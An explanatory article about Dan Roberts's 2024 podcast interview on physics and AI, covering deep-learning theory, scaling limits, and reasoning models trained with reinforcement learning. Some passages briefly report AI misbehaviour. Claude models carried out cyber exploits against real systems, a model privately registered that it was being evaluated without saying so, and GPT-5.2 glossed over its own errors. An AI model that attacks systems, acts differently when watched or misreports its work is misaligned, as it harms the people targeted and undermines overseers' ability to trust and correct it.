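# Sonya Huang's Training Data conversation with Dan Roberts on AI, physics and reasoning

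## What was this conversation, and what did the speakers know when they recorded it?

*OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* is a podcast episode of about 42 minutes, released on 22 October 2024. It is part of *Training Data*, a series in which partners at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies, talk to people who build AI. The hosts, Sequoia partners Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, interview Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist who had moved into AI research and by then worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

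Huang and Roberts recorded the conversation before Roberts started at OpenAI, so it isn't an insider's account of o1, the company's first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model that learns, largely by trial and reward, to work through a problem at length before answering. Huang added a spoken introduction months later, in which she tells listeners that Roberts became a core contributor to o1.

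### The speakers

Roberts describes his route from physics to AI on his website, danintheory. As an undergraduate he worked on invisibility cloaks. He then studied at Cambridge and Oxford, took a doctorate in theoretical physics at MIT and did postdoctoral research on black holes and quantum chaos at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, before becoming a research scientist at Facebook AI Research. In 2019 Salesforce bought Diffeo, an AI start-up he had co-founded in 2012, and he moved to Salesforce with it. He was next an AI Fellow at Sequoia, where he says he "tried and failed to found a new AI company". At OpenAI he first led a team called Foundations of Reinforcement Learning, and he now writes that he leads "Frontiers". He also co-wrote a textbook that applies the methods of physics to neural networks, and an essay on black holes and runaway machine intelligence.

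Roberts tells Huang that he took an AI course in college, found it full of hand-written rules of the "if this happens, do that" kind, and dismissed the subject. A year or two later, as a graduate student in Britain, he discovered machine learning, in which a flexible program adapts to examples. It looked to him like something a physicist could study.

Huang had worked at Goldman Sachs and in private equity, but she says in *Sonya Huang*, her profile on Sequoia Capital's site, that she doesn't think of herself as a finance person. In college she trained neural networks on brain scans and astrophysics data. She met OpenAI's team more than a year before ChatGPT launched, and she compares their work making one kind of model ever larger to the discovery of fire. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward* that Grady and Alfred Lin later took over the firm's leadership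 from Botha, in November 2025.

### When they spoke

The conversation was probably recorded around May 2024, about five months before the episode appeared. Roberts says at the start that it is "probably" his second-to-last day at Sequoia, and a third-party career profile, The Org's *Daniel A. Roberts*, lists him at OpenAI from May 2024. He also says that AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, "just came out", and DeepMind released it that same month.

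In September 2024, during those five months, OpenAI released a preview of o1. Bob McGrew, the company's former head of research, also gives that date in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. On 2 October *Training Data* carried an interview about o1 with three OpenAI researchers, including Noam Brown. In his own recording, Roberts refers to Brown as a possible future guest ("if you have him on"), so anyone following the series heard the Brown interview first, although it was recorded later.

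Roberts says of his new job at OpenAI, "I have no idea what I'll be working on". The newest OpenAI model he names is GPT-4. He may have picked up hints while OpenAI was hiring him, but he describes no unreleased system, and he bases his remarks about machine reasoning on public research into games. People at Sequoia also knew the general idea. Grady offers "reasoning" as an example of a possible next breakthrough, and he knows that Brown likes to ask whether a model with enough time to think could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The remarks on reasoning are therefore forecasts by well-informed people and should be judged as forecasts.

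### What they talked about

In her introduction, Huang asks what physics can teach us about AI, including the limits on its growth and whether anyone can understand it. She also asks what AI can teach us about physics, mathematics and how the world works. The hosts share the questioning fairly evenly, and people describing the conversation later can easily credit a question to the wrong host.

| Host | Question | Roberts's answer, in brief |
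| --- | --- | --- |
| Grady | What does it mean to be intelligent? | Roughly, to do the things that humans do |
| Huang | Why do so many former physicists work on AI? | Partly fashion, partly a real fit of methods |
| Grady | How does a system-level view differ from a microscopic one? | As the gas laws differ from an account of single molecules |
| Huang | Will scaling alone make AI as efficient as a brain? | Probably not; that takes new ideas |
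| Grady | Is the pendulum swinging from scale back to ideas? | Both matter, and they work together |
| Huang | Does AI need a Manhattan Project? | Perhaps OpenAI can be that |
| Huang | Are neural networks a hopeless black box? | No; science will catch up |
| Grady | Can AI help with mathematics and physics? | Yes, and mathematics will be easier |
| Grady | Is there a Riemann hypothesis of physics for AI to attack? | He names one, but doubts that physics is mostly about proofs |
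| Huang | Why start with the hardest subjects? | For a machine they may be the easy ones |
| Grady | What is exciting over five months, five years, five decades? | The next models first; within five years, an end to scaling |

### The terms they use

Most of this turns on a few technical ideas, which the speakers mostly take for granted.

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of one. The first stage of its training is called pre-training. Given the text "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the next word in the source text is "mat", the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that "mat" gets a slightly higher probability next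 time. After this has been repeated over trillions of tokens, the model writes fluent prose and has learned many facts.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things, and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward, so it doesn't need a text to copy. Another *Training Data* episode gives an industrial example. The engineer Jim Gao, then at Google, saw running a data centre as a game that RL could win. The moves are equipment settings, and the score is the energy saved. According to Sequoia Capital, his first pilot saved 40%.

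A scaling law is a measured relationship that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. In a made-up example, a laboratory trains three models, each with ten times the computation of the last, and measures errors of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. Each step cuts the error by a tenth, so the laboratory can expect an error of about 2.19 from a fourth model before training it. (The error is roughly 3 × C^−0.046, where C is the computation in multiples of the first run.) Roberts cautions that the law predicts the training error, which is hard to translate into what a model can actually do.

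Inference-time compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while working on an answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 can answer immediately, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. The parameters are the same in both cases, but the second approach uses more tokens and is more likely to give the right answer.

### Why physicists go into AI

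Huang asks whether physicists are moving into AI by coincidence, through herd behaviour or because they suit the work. Roberts says it is all three. He accepts the standing joke that physicists take their hammer into other people's subjects and treat everything as a nail. He also points out that physicists who left universities used to go into quantitative finance, and later into data science.

His more serious reason is that large neural networks suit the way physicists work. Physicists propose a simple model, run experiments, find out where the model fails and try again. With neural networks, a researcher can run many experiments and get results quickly. The mathematics is also familiar to physicists, and Roberts thinks much of it differs from the tools of theoretical computer science. He also distinguishes being an excellent engineer from being a scientist, and thinks these systems require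 some science.

Later, while answering Grady, Roberts brings up a stranger motive. He says some theoretical physicists have a growing sense, "maybe even approaching a dread", that the quickest way to answer their own question is to stop working on it. If AI will soon solve such problems, physicists would best spend their time helping to build it. Roberts doesn't know how seriously anyone takes this, but he says people in his old field discuss it.

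I think the point about finance weakens the point about method. If physicists went first to banks, then to data science and then to AI laboratories, the simplest explanation is that they go wherever there are well-paid and interesting quantitative jobs. The fit between physics and neural networks may explain why physicists, including Roberts, do well in AI once they arrive, but that is different from explaining why they went there.

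### The Manhattan Project remark

Huang then asks whether AI needs a national or international equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Roberts answers by describing how he chose his job. He had been talking with Shaun Maguire, the Sequoia partner who first brought him to the firm, about whether to found a start-up. Maguire told him that the Manhattan Project was the place for a physicist to be in the 1940s, and that OpenAI is that place now. Roberts concludes that "maybe we don't need a public sector organized Manhattan Project", since OpenAI could fill the role.

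Before giving Maguire's line, Roberts says that he means the scale and organisation of the project, not its harmful effects. When Huang repeats the comparison with delight, he says that it may not be a quote "that we want to be taken out of context", limits it again to "scale and ambition", and asks to leave it as something nuanced. Sequoia's editors nonetheless opened the episode with the remark, without Maguire's name or the caveats. The written summary on Sequoia Capital's site presents the idea as Roberts's own view, although he had offered it as a colleague's career advice, with a "maybe".

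The US government has since made the comparison in earnest. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order President Trump issued on 24 November 2025, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train models and run AI agents to test hypotheses. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that officials compared the mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s moonshot*.

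The likeness is weaker than the order's language suggests. The order names no budget and makes much of the work "subject to available appropriations", so the money depends on Congress. Its purpose is to apply AI to science, whereas Huang had asked about an effort to build AI. The government's project also relies on private companies, including OpenAI, which Roberts had imagined taking the place of a public project. Kevin Weil, then head of OpenAI's science effort, discussed the company's part in the mission in Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026).

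### Sequoia's stake in OpenAI

Maguire gave his advice as a partner at Sequoia Capital, which owns part of OpenAI. Sequoia's page on OpenAI dates the partnership to 2021, names Grady and Huang among the partners responsible, and lists this episode. Holmes, in *Why Sequoia’s Shaun Maguire is Betting on a Year-Old AI Video Startup*, also reports that the firm owns OpenAI shares, but adds that Maguire is a friend of Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Sequoia has since invested more, in a $122 billion funding round that closed in March 2026 and valued OpenAI at $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a further round in November, but the report's sources did not name the backers.

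So two part-owners of OpenAI, in effect, were interviewing a man who was about to join it. That is a good reason to discount the praise for the company, and especially the choice of opening clip. It matters less for what Roberts says about physics or mathematics, which other people can check. He also did little to promote OpenAI as an investment. When asked about the next five years, he told his hosts that there might be another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up, or that AI might be over and investors would have moved on to the next exciting thing.

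## What does physics say about how neural networks work and how large they can grow?

When Grady asked how a system-level view differs from a microscopic one, Roberts gave the steam engine as an example. Engineers first built working engines. Physicists then wrote down the laws of thermodynamics, which relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and could use them without knowing what a gas consists of. Physicists later showed that the same laws follow from the motion of molecules. Roberts expects the science of neural networks to develop similarly.

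### Molecules and parameters

In his 2023 essay *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts works out the comparison for a room holding about 10^25 gas molecules. A physicist could in principle follow every molecule, record each collision with a wall and add up the forces. That would explain how pressure arises, but not why it rises when the room warms up. The explanation comes from the spread of molecular speeds, which yields the ideal gas law, in which pressure is proportional to temperature at a fixed volume. Real gases depart slightly from this law, and physicists can calculate the departures step by step. They use the term "effective theory" for a description like this, which leaves out microscopic detail but can be corrected systematically.

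In a language model, the parameters are like the molecules. The code and the parameters determine exactly how the model turns a prompt into a reply, and an engineer can print out every parameter. But nobody can tell from those numbers why the model wrote one sentence rather than another.

Roberts is hopeful because very large systems are often simpler than small ones. The mathematical reason is the central limit theorem. When many independent random quantities are added together, their total follows a bell curve, almost regardless of how each quantity behaves. A single die gives every number from 1 to 6 equally often, but the total of a hundred dice roughly follows a bell curve centred on 350 and falls within 17 of that about two-thirds of the time. Two numbers, the centre and the spread, are enough to describe the curve.

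### A signal passing through fifty layers

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a book based on research with Boris Hanin, applies this reasoning to neural networks. Its simplest results are about networks before training, when their parameters are still random.

Each unit takes the outputs of the n units in the layer below, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, and adds the results. The designer chooses a number C and draws the weights at random with mean zero and variance C/n. Because the sum has many independent terms, it follows a bell curve, and its variance K measures how strong the signal is in that layer.

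The unit then applies a simple rule. In the common type called a ReLU, it passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Positive and negative sums are equally likely, so the rule removes half of the mean square and leaves K/2. The next layer adds up n of these outputs with fresh weights of variance C/n, so its variance is n × (C/n) × (K/2). If the units add no constants of their own (called biases), then:

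K in the next layer = (C/2) × K

After 50 layers, the variance has changed by a factor of (C/2)^50. With C = 2, it stays the same. With C = 1, it shrinks by a factor of about 10^15, so almost nothing of the input reaches the output. With C = 3, it grows by a factor of about 6 × 10^8. A seemingly small choice about the starting weights therefore determines whether a deep network can be trained.

The value C = 2 matches the book's result, and practitioners already used it under the name Kaiming initialisation. Roberts and Yaida add a general method that also gives the right setting for other types of unit. They point out that even at C = 2, the difference between two inputs slowly fades with depth, though far more gently than under the exponential decay at C = 1.

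The formula is exact only for infinitely wide layers, and such networks are a poor model of real ones. Roberts and Yaida show that an infinitely wide network can't learn new internal representations of its input, because the signals in its middle layers stay as they were at the random start throughout training. So they use the infinitely wide network as a starting point, as physicists use the ideal gas, and calculate a correction proportional to 1/n.

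For ReLU networks at C = 2, the correction makes signal strength vary from one random start to another, with a relative variance of about 5 × depth/width. In a network with 50 layers of 1,000 units, the relative variance is 0.25, so signal strength typically differs from its average by about 50%. With 10,000 units per layer, the variance falls to 0.025 and the typical difference to about 16%. For tanh, another common type of unit, the coefficient is 2/3 instead of 5, but the variance is still proportional to depth/width. As long as that ratio is small, one correction describes the network well. When depth far exceeds width, the network behaves chaotically and no simple theory works.

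The same method covers training. The output of a trained network can be written as an infinite series in how far training has moved the parameters. At infinite width only two terms remain, and with the first correction for finite width there are four. With those four terms, the theoretical network can learn representations, and the result depends on the training procedure, as it does in practice.

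Most of the book concerns multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. An appendix adds residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. The detailed calculations don't cover transformers, the more elaborate design used in language models. Roberts and Yaida say they chose perceptrons for teaching purposes and expect many of the results to carry over. The book includes no experimental tests, but they say they ran some privately and that readers can easily do the same. That is true of the variance formula, which takes a few lines of code to check, but readers have to connect the harder results to real systems themselves.

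### Can anyone understand these systems?

Huang asks whether neural networks are a hopeless black box. In Sequoia Capital's transcript, Roberts says his contrarian position within AI is "that we can really understand these systems". He cites the simplicity that comes from averaging, but adds, "I'm not saying this is what happens exactly in large language models". He is confident the methods will carry over, perhaps with help from AI tools.

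The gas comparison is weak here because shuffling the parameters of a trained language model makes it produce gibberish, whereas shuffling the molecules in a room leaves the pressure unchanged. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge that useful output depends on the particular values training has found. Averaging can be used to work out how strongly signals travel or how fast the error falls. It is much less clear that it can explain why a model gave a user false information, which is the kind of thing people usually want to know when they call AI a black box.

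The best recent support for Roberts comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They propose a "learning mechanics" and offer five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

- simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly
- informative limits, such as infinite width
- simple measured laws, including scaling laws
- methods for separating out the settings of the training procedure
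- behaviour that recurs across very different networks

Some of this is already useful. For example, engineers can tune certain settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. But Simon and colleagues call present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in day-to-day practice. They intend their theory to predict coarse statistics, and compare it to physics. They leave the explanation of particular mechanisms inside a model to mechanistic interpretability, a field they compare to biology.

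That other field has lowered its ambitions. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed mainly to break networks into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and other work was more urgent because Claude models had carried out cyber exploits against real systems. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly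 on safety.

Partial understanding can still be valuable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of its internal activity in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description. More accurate reconstructions earned higher rewards. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes registered that it was being evaluated without saying so in its output. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

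Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, discusses a famous unit in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many people took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of units. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata argues that the unit detects a V shape common to both. He also found that, after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99–100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. But *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

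Roberts's claim therefore looks good for anything that can be averaged over, but unproven for why a network gives a particular answer. It is still reasonable to expect, as he did, that science will catch up, but it hasn't yet.

### How many more generations can anyone pay for?

Roberts also uses physics to ask how large AI systems can get. On the podcast he phrased the question as "What is the final GPT?", and he expected money to run out first. In his essay, he puts the cost of a computer able to train the best language models in 2023 at about $100 million and supposes that each generation costs ten times as much as the last.

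| Cost of the computer | Who could pay for it |
| --- | --- |
| $100 million | AI companies in 2023 |
| $1 billion | AI companies, for the next generation |
| $10 billion | Some very large technology companies |
| $100 billion | At most a few companies; perhaps the US government |
| $1 trillion | The US government, at the very limit |
| $10 trillion | The whole world acting together |
| $100 trillion | Nobody: this is about a year of world output |

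By this count, private companies had two or three generations of models left, which would take OpenAI to GPT-6 or GPT-7. If the whole world pooled its resources, it could build about five.

Engineering also limits how large neural networks can grow. Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by another factor of four before heat causes errors in their calculations. A cluster of a million servers, with eight million GPUs (the chips that train and run AI), would need as much power as New York City at its summer peak. Signals also take longer to cross a larger data centre, because nothing travels faster than light.

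### A black hole made of servers

If someone overcame all of this and kept adding servers, Roberts points out, the pile would eventually collapse into a black hole. This happens when a mass M fits inside the radius R = 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Doubling the number of servers doubles the mass and therefore this critical radius, but it makes a ball of servers only about 1.26 times as wide, because volume grows with the cube of the radius. With enough servers, the critical radius therefore exceeds the ball's radius.

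Roberts takes an Nvidia server with eight GPUs, a mass of 130 kg and a volume of 0.15 cubic metres. A ball of N such servers has a radius of about 0.33 × N^(1/3) metres and a critical radius of about 1.9 × 10^−25 × N metres. The two are equal when N is about 2 × 10^36, or about 2 × 10^37 GPUs, which Roberts gives as roughly 10^37. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on something like 10^4 GPUs.

The ball would have nearly three times the radius of the Earth's orbit and would weigh as much as 150 million Suns. Turning the entire Earth into servers would yield about 4 × 10^23 GPUs, roughly 50 trillion times too few. The calculation proves that computation has a limit, but we can learn almost nothing from such a remote limit about what people, or AI systems, could build.

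### What the limit says about dangerous AI

Roberts is arguing against people who imagine that a superintelligent AI could do anything logically possible. His examples include an AI that escapes from a laptop by creating artificial life over the internet, and one that tortures a perfect simulation of its user. Such fears often rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one. Roberts replies that this cycle has to stop somewhere. Physics rules out an infinitely powerful machine god but still allows an "incredibly transformative technology", and he calls the remaining outcomes no less crucial. He says he doesn't know whether the limit would prevent the artificial life or the simulations.

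The black hole calculation is an argument against infinitely powerful AI, but an AI system could be dangerous just by being enough better than people at something like breaking into computers or designing a virus. Nothing in the calculation suggests that this takes anywhere near 10^37 GPUs.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives a more useful estimate. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software and better chips as well as more chips. The estimate excludes human obstacles such as regulation.

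They estimate that software alone could raise effective compute by about 13 powers of ten. All of a person's learning takes about 10^24 calculations, while they expected GPT-6 to need about 10^29, a gap of five powers of ten. Better data and better methods than the brain's might add another 4 to 12, giving a range of 9 to 17 with 13 in the middle. Improving chips could add about six more before they reach the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information. Building more chips could add about five using solar energy collected on Earth, and a further nine using all the energy of the Sun. The total is about 24 powers of ten on Earth, or 33 with the whole Sun.

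Davidson and colleagues say these numbers are rough, and the software estimate relies on a guess about a model that didn't exist yet. But even if that estimate is a million times too high, software could still make AI ten million times more efficient without any more GPUs. The essay's hardware limits don't rule this out. Roberts is right that an intelligence explosion would end, but AI could improve enormously before it did.

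### Has scaling started to end?

Near the end of the podcast, Roberts says he imagines that "within the next five years, we'll see that scaling will terminate". That might happen because AI has created some kind of utopia, or because further progress needs new ideas. Five years from the recording is around the middle of 2029, so about half of that time has passed.

Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed but is still fast. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The total stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The number of tokens customers want appears to be rising much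 faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*

Spending on computing has risen quickly through the levels Roberts described. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. This total covers experiments and answering customers as well as training models, whereas Roberts was estimating the price of a computer, not annual spending. Still, private investors have provided more than he might have guessed. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round alone raised more than $100 billion, the level at which he started looking to governments for funding.

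His deadline seems sensible on the same figures. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach about $1.8 trillion a year by mid-2029, well above what Roberts thought the US government could spend. One company is very unlikely to spend that much, so growth will probably have to slow by then.

That wouldn't necessarily mean AI stops improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Stewart (2026) reported in an earlier issue that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Companies are also getting more out of the hardware they have. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6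 times.

Chip sales also don't show whether laboratories are still scaling in the sense Roberts mainly meant, which was building ever larger models in the line of GPT-2 and GPT-4. Sales could look much the same if laboratories had already stopped making their models bigger and were using new chips for reinforcement learning, or to let models work longer on each answer.

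## Why would a model reason better if it had longer to think?

When Roberts spoke to Huang and Grady, no company yet sold a language model trained to work longer on harder questions. He gave reasons to expect such a model to do well, some based on his view of how scale and ideas work together and the rest on games.

### Scale and ideas

Huang quoted an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times less efficient than brains, and asked whether scaling would close the gap. Roberts took the comparison to be mainly about learning. His 19-month-old was starting to speak in sentences after hearing far fewer words than the trillions of tokens a language model reads. A rough calculation gives a gap close to Karpathy's estimate. A child who hears 10 million words a year has heard about 16 million by that age, and a model trained on 10 trillion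 tokens has read some 600,000 times as much. Roberts thought that matching human efficiency would take "non-trivial ideas", and he was joining OpenAI because he saw a lot to gain from ideas that go beyond scaling.

In Sequoia Capital's transcript, Grady asks whether the pendulum is swinging back from scale to ideas. Roberts cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL. He sums it up as the claim that scaling always beats ideas, but says the real answer is "more of a synergy between the two". The transformer, for example, was a good idea partly because it suited the chips of its time. Other designs might have worked just as well in principle, but researchers couldn't have made them as large. He also thinks the pendulum is partly an illusion. Researchers who are short of computing power think about ideas, and when they get more of it, they get many results quickly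 and scale seems to explain everything.

Sutton's essay leaves more room for ideas than that summary suggests. He argued against building human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules of thumb, into programs. He favoured general methods that keep improving as computers get faster, and named two, learning and search. Letting a model work longer on an answer resembles search, so it fits his argument. Huang later interviewed Sutton and called the essay "the bible of the field" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

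### Looking ahead in a game

In Roberts's argument from games, a player in a difficult position can either make the move that looks right or work out what would happen after each possible move. A program can also calculate ahead. It tries a move, plays out likely replies, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best average result. This works because a game ends in a clear win or loss, so the program can tell a good line of play from a bad one. Its parameters don't change during the search. They supply a general instinct for every position, and the search adds calculation about the current one.

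Extra thinking time can make an enormous difference. Noam Brown, who built poker programs before joining OpenAI, says in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to play instantly. DeepMind's 2017 paper on a successor, AlphaGo Zero, reported an Elo rating of 3,055 for its network without search and 5,185 for the program with a few seconds of search per move. That gap corresponds to about 200,000 wins for every loss.

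Brown points out that AlphaGo's search method suited Go but doesn't work in poker, so each game needed its own. He also says extra time should help when an answer is easier to verify than to generate. A person with enough time can solve a Sudoku by trying possibilities, because a correct grid is easy to recognise. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can think about it for two years and still not know. Roberts expected some mathematics to be like Sudoku, since a proof can be checked.

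### What OpenAI added in o1

OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but other laboratories have since published similar methods. Suppose the training set contains a problem whose answer is 204. The model writes eight solutions, and three of them end in 204. Training makes the tokens in those three a little more likely and the tokens in the other five a little less likely, then moves on to the next problem. If solutions that include checking reach the right answer more often, checking becomes more common without anyone having to teach it to the model.

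Writing a long solution helps a language model because it lets the model do more calculation before answering. The model does a roughly fixed amount for each token, so writing 10,000 tokens involves about a thousand times as much calculation as writing ten. The model can also use the text as scratch paper.

Hunter Lightman, who had spent years trying to get OpenAI's models to do mathematics, says he was convinced when a new model outscored all the team's specially built systems and he read its work. The model would get stuck, write that it had gone wrong and go back to find another route. He had doubted that a program that only predicts the next token would ever do this. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, showed that the method can work with simple rewards. It trained R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. The model's solutions grew longer during training,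 and its score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

OpenAI had used the same contest to introduce o1 in September 2024. The AIME has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking trivial. These were OpenAI's results on the 2024 papers:

| Method | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 74% |
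| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as chosen by a trained scorer | 93% |

The version that customers could use that month, o1-preview, was weaker and got about 45% with one answer per problem. People who quote 83% or 93% as o1's score are describing results from many attempts at each problem. Voting works when a model's mistakes are scattered. If the model finds the right answer 40% of the time and otherwise gives a different wrong number each time, the right answer wins easily. But if it makes the same mistake most of the time, voting will almost always pick that mistake.

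The new model's strengths were also uneven. Lightman says that at an international programming contest, o1 got half credit on a problem most human contestants did badly on, but could barely start another that they found manageable.

### How much longer thinking buys

Models can now use far more time than o1 could. The team behind OpenAI's 2025 result at the International Mathematical Olympiad increased the model's working time from seconds to hours, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown says that GPT-5.5 can work productively for weeks with suitable software around it, and that the AI Security Institute found models were still improving after 100 million tokens. Brown privately tests each new model by asking it to write poker programs. GPT-5.2 helped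 him write one for the final stage of a hand about five times faster than he could have alone, although it often glossed over its own errors. GPT-5.5 could write one almost unaided.

Brown concludes that a single score no longer describes a model, because the same model does much better with a budget of $10,000 than with $10. He wants testers to fix a budget or plot performance against spending. The budget also matters when companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but most of their policies don't specify how much computation the tests should allow.

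In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rises with both training and thinking time, but computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain takes several times more computation than the last. On the AIME, generating 64 times as many answers raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The reviewer in *o3 Turns Pro* found that o3-pro, which used much more computation on each question than OpenAI's o3, gave better answers at about ten times the price, but was often not worth the wait. Brown also thinks most people do better by going back and forth with a model quickly than by leaving it alone for a week.

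Karpathy has compared RL to sucking supervision through a straw. A model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas pre-training corrects it at every token. RL started from a small share of training budgets, so its early growth was cheap. If RL takes 1% of a training budget, a laboratory can do ten times as much RL for 9% more money. Another tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original budget, and the next to eleven times. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

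### The cherry and the cake

Roberts returned to Sequoia's AI Ascent conference in May 2025 and argued for more RL anyway. In the talk, published by Sequoia as *9 Years to AGI?* (2025), he shows a question in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, that a colleague had given to o3 as a picture of a sheet of paper. The model zoomed in on the diagram, worked for about a minute and got the right answer. Roberts needed about three hours to check it, even though the calculation is in four textbooks he owns, because he had to follow every step and every minus sign. Checking therefore took far longer than generating, the reverse of Brown's Sudoku case. Because the result was already known, the example shows speed and accuracy more than discovery.

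He then showed a well-known slide by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, in which learning by prediction is a large cake and RL is the cherry on top. Roberts wanted to crush the cake under a giant cherry. In his sketch, GPT-4o used only pre-training, o1 added a little RL, o3 used more, and later models would use most of their computation for RL. He said the proportions were only illustrative. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller runs, but it had no equally established way to predict the results of RL, so it would also need new scaling laws.

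Roberts considered why models that know so much hadn't discovered anything like general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He suggested that researchers might be asking the wrong questions, or might have trained models on too many contest problems, but his main answer was to scale RL further. A year earlier he had stressed ideas. The two positions are compatible, because RL on language models was the new idea and researchers had to scale it up to see what it could do.

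By June 2026 RL's role had apparently grown. Roberts appeared on the investor Matt Turck's podcast, and the programme's description, reproduced in *AI 行业热点* (2026), lists chapters on why RL "may now be 'the cake'" and on a contrarian view of the Bitter Lesson. In the opening clip, Roberts says a model made a mathematical discovery partly by assuming that a conjecture was false, and that following such a long calculation takes "strong conviction".

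### Nine years to general relativity

Roberts ended his 2025 talk by forecasting that a model able to discover general relativity was nine years away. He imagined giving Einstein an exam question on general relativity in 1907, when Einstein was starting work on the theory. Einstein would have needed about eight years to answer, because he would have had to discover the theory first. At the time of the talk, AI could complete tasks of about an hour, and that length was doubling every seven months. Roberts counted 16 doublings from one hour to eight years, which would take about nine years.

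The calculation is right if Einstein worked around the clock for eight years. That is about 70,000 hours, or 16 doublings, which take 9.3 years at seven months each. At 2,000 working hours a year, his task would take 16,000 hours, or 14 doublings.

The rate comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and it has also increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, but at 130.8 days since 2023.

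| Starting point | Einstein's task | Doubling time | Doublings | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour, May 2025 | 70,000 hours | 7 months | 16 | September 2034 |
| 1 hour, May 2025 | 16,000 hours | 7 months | 14 | July 2033 |
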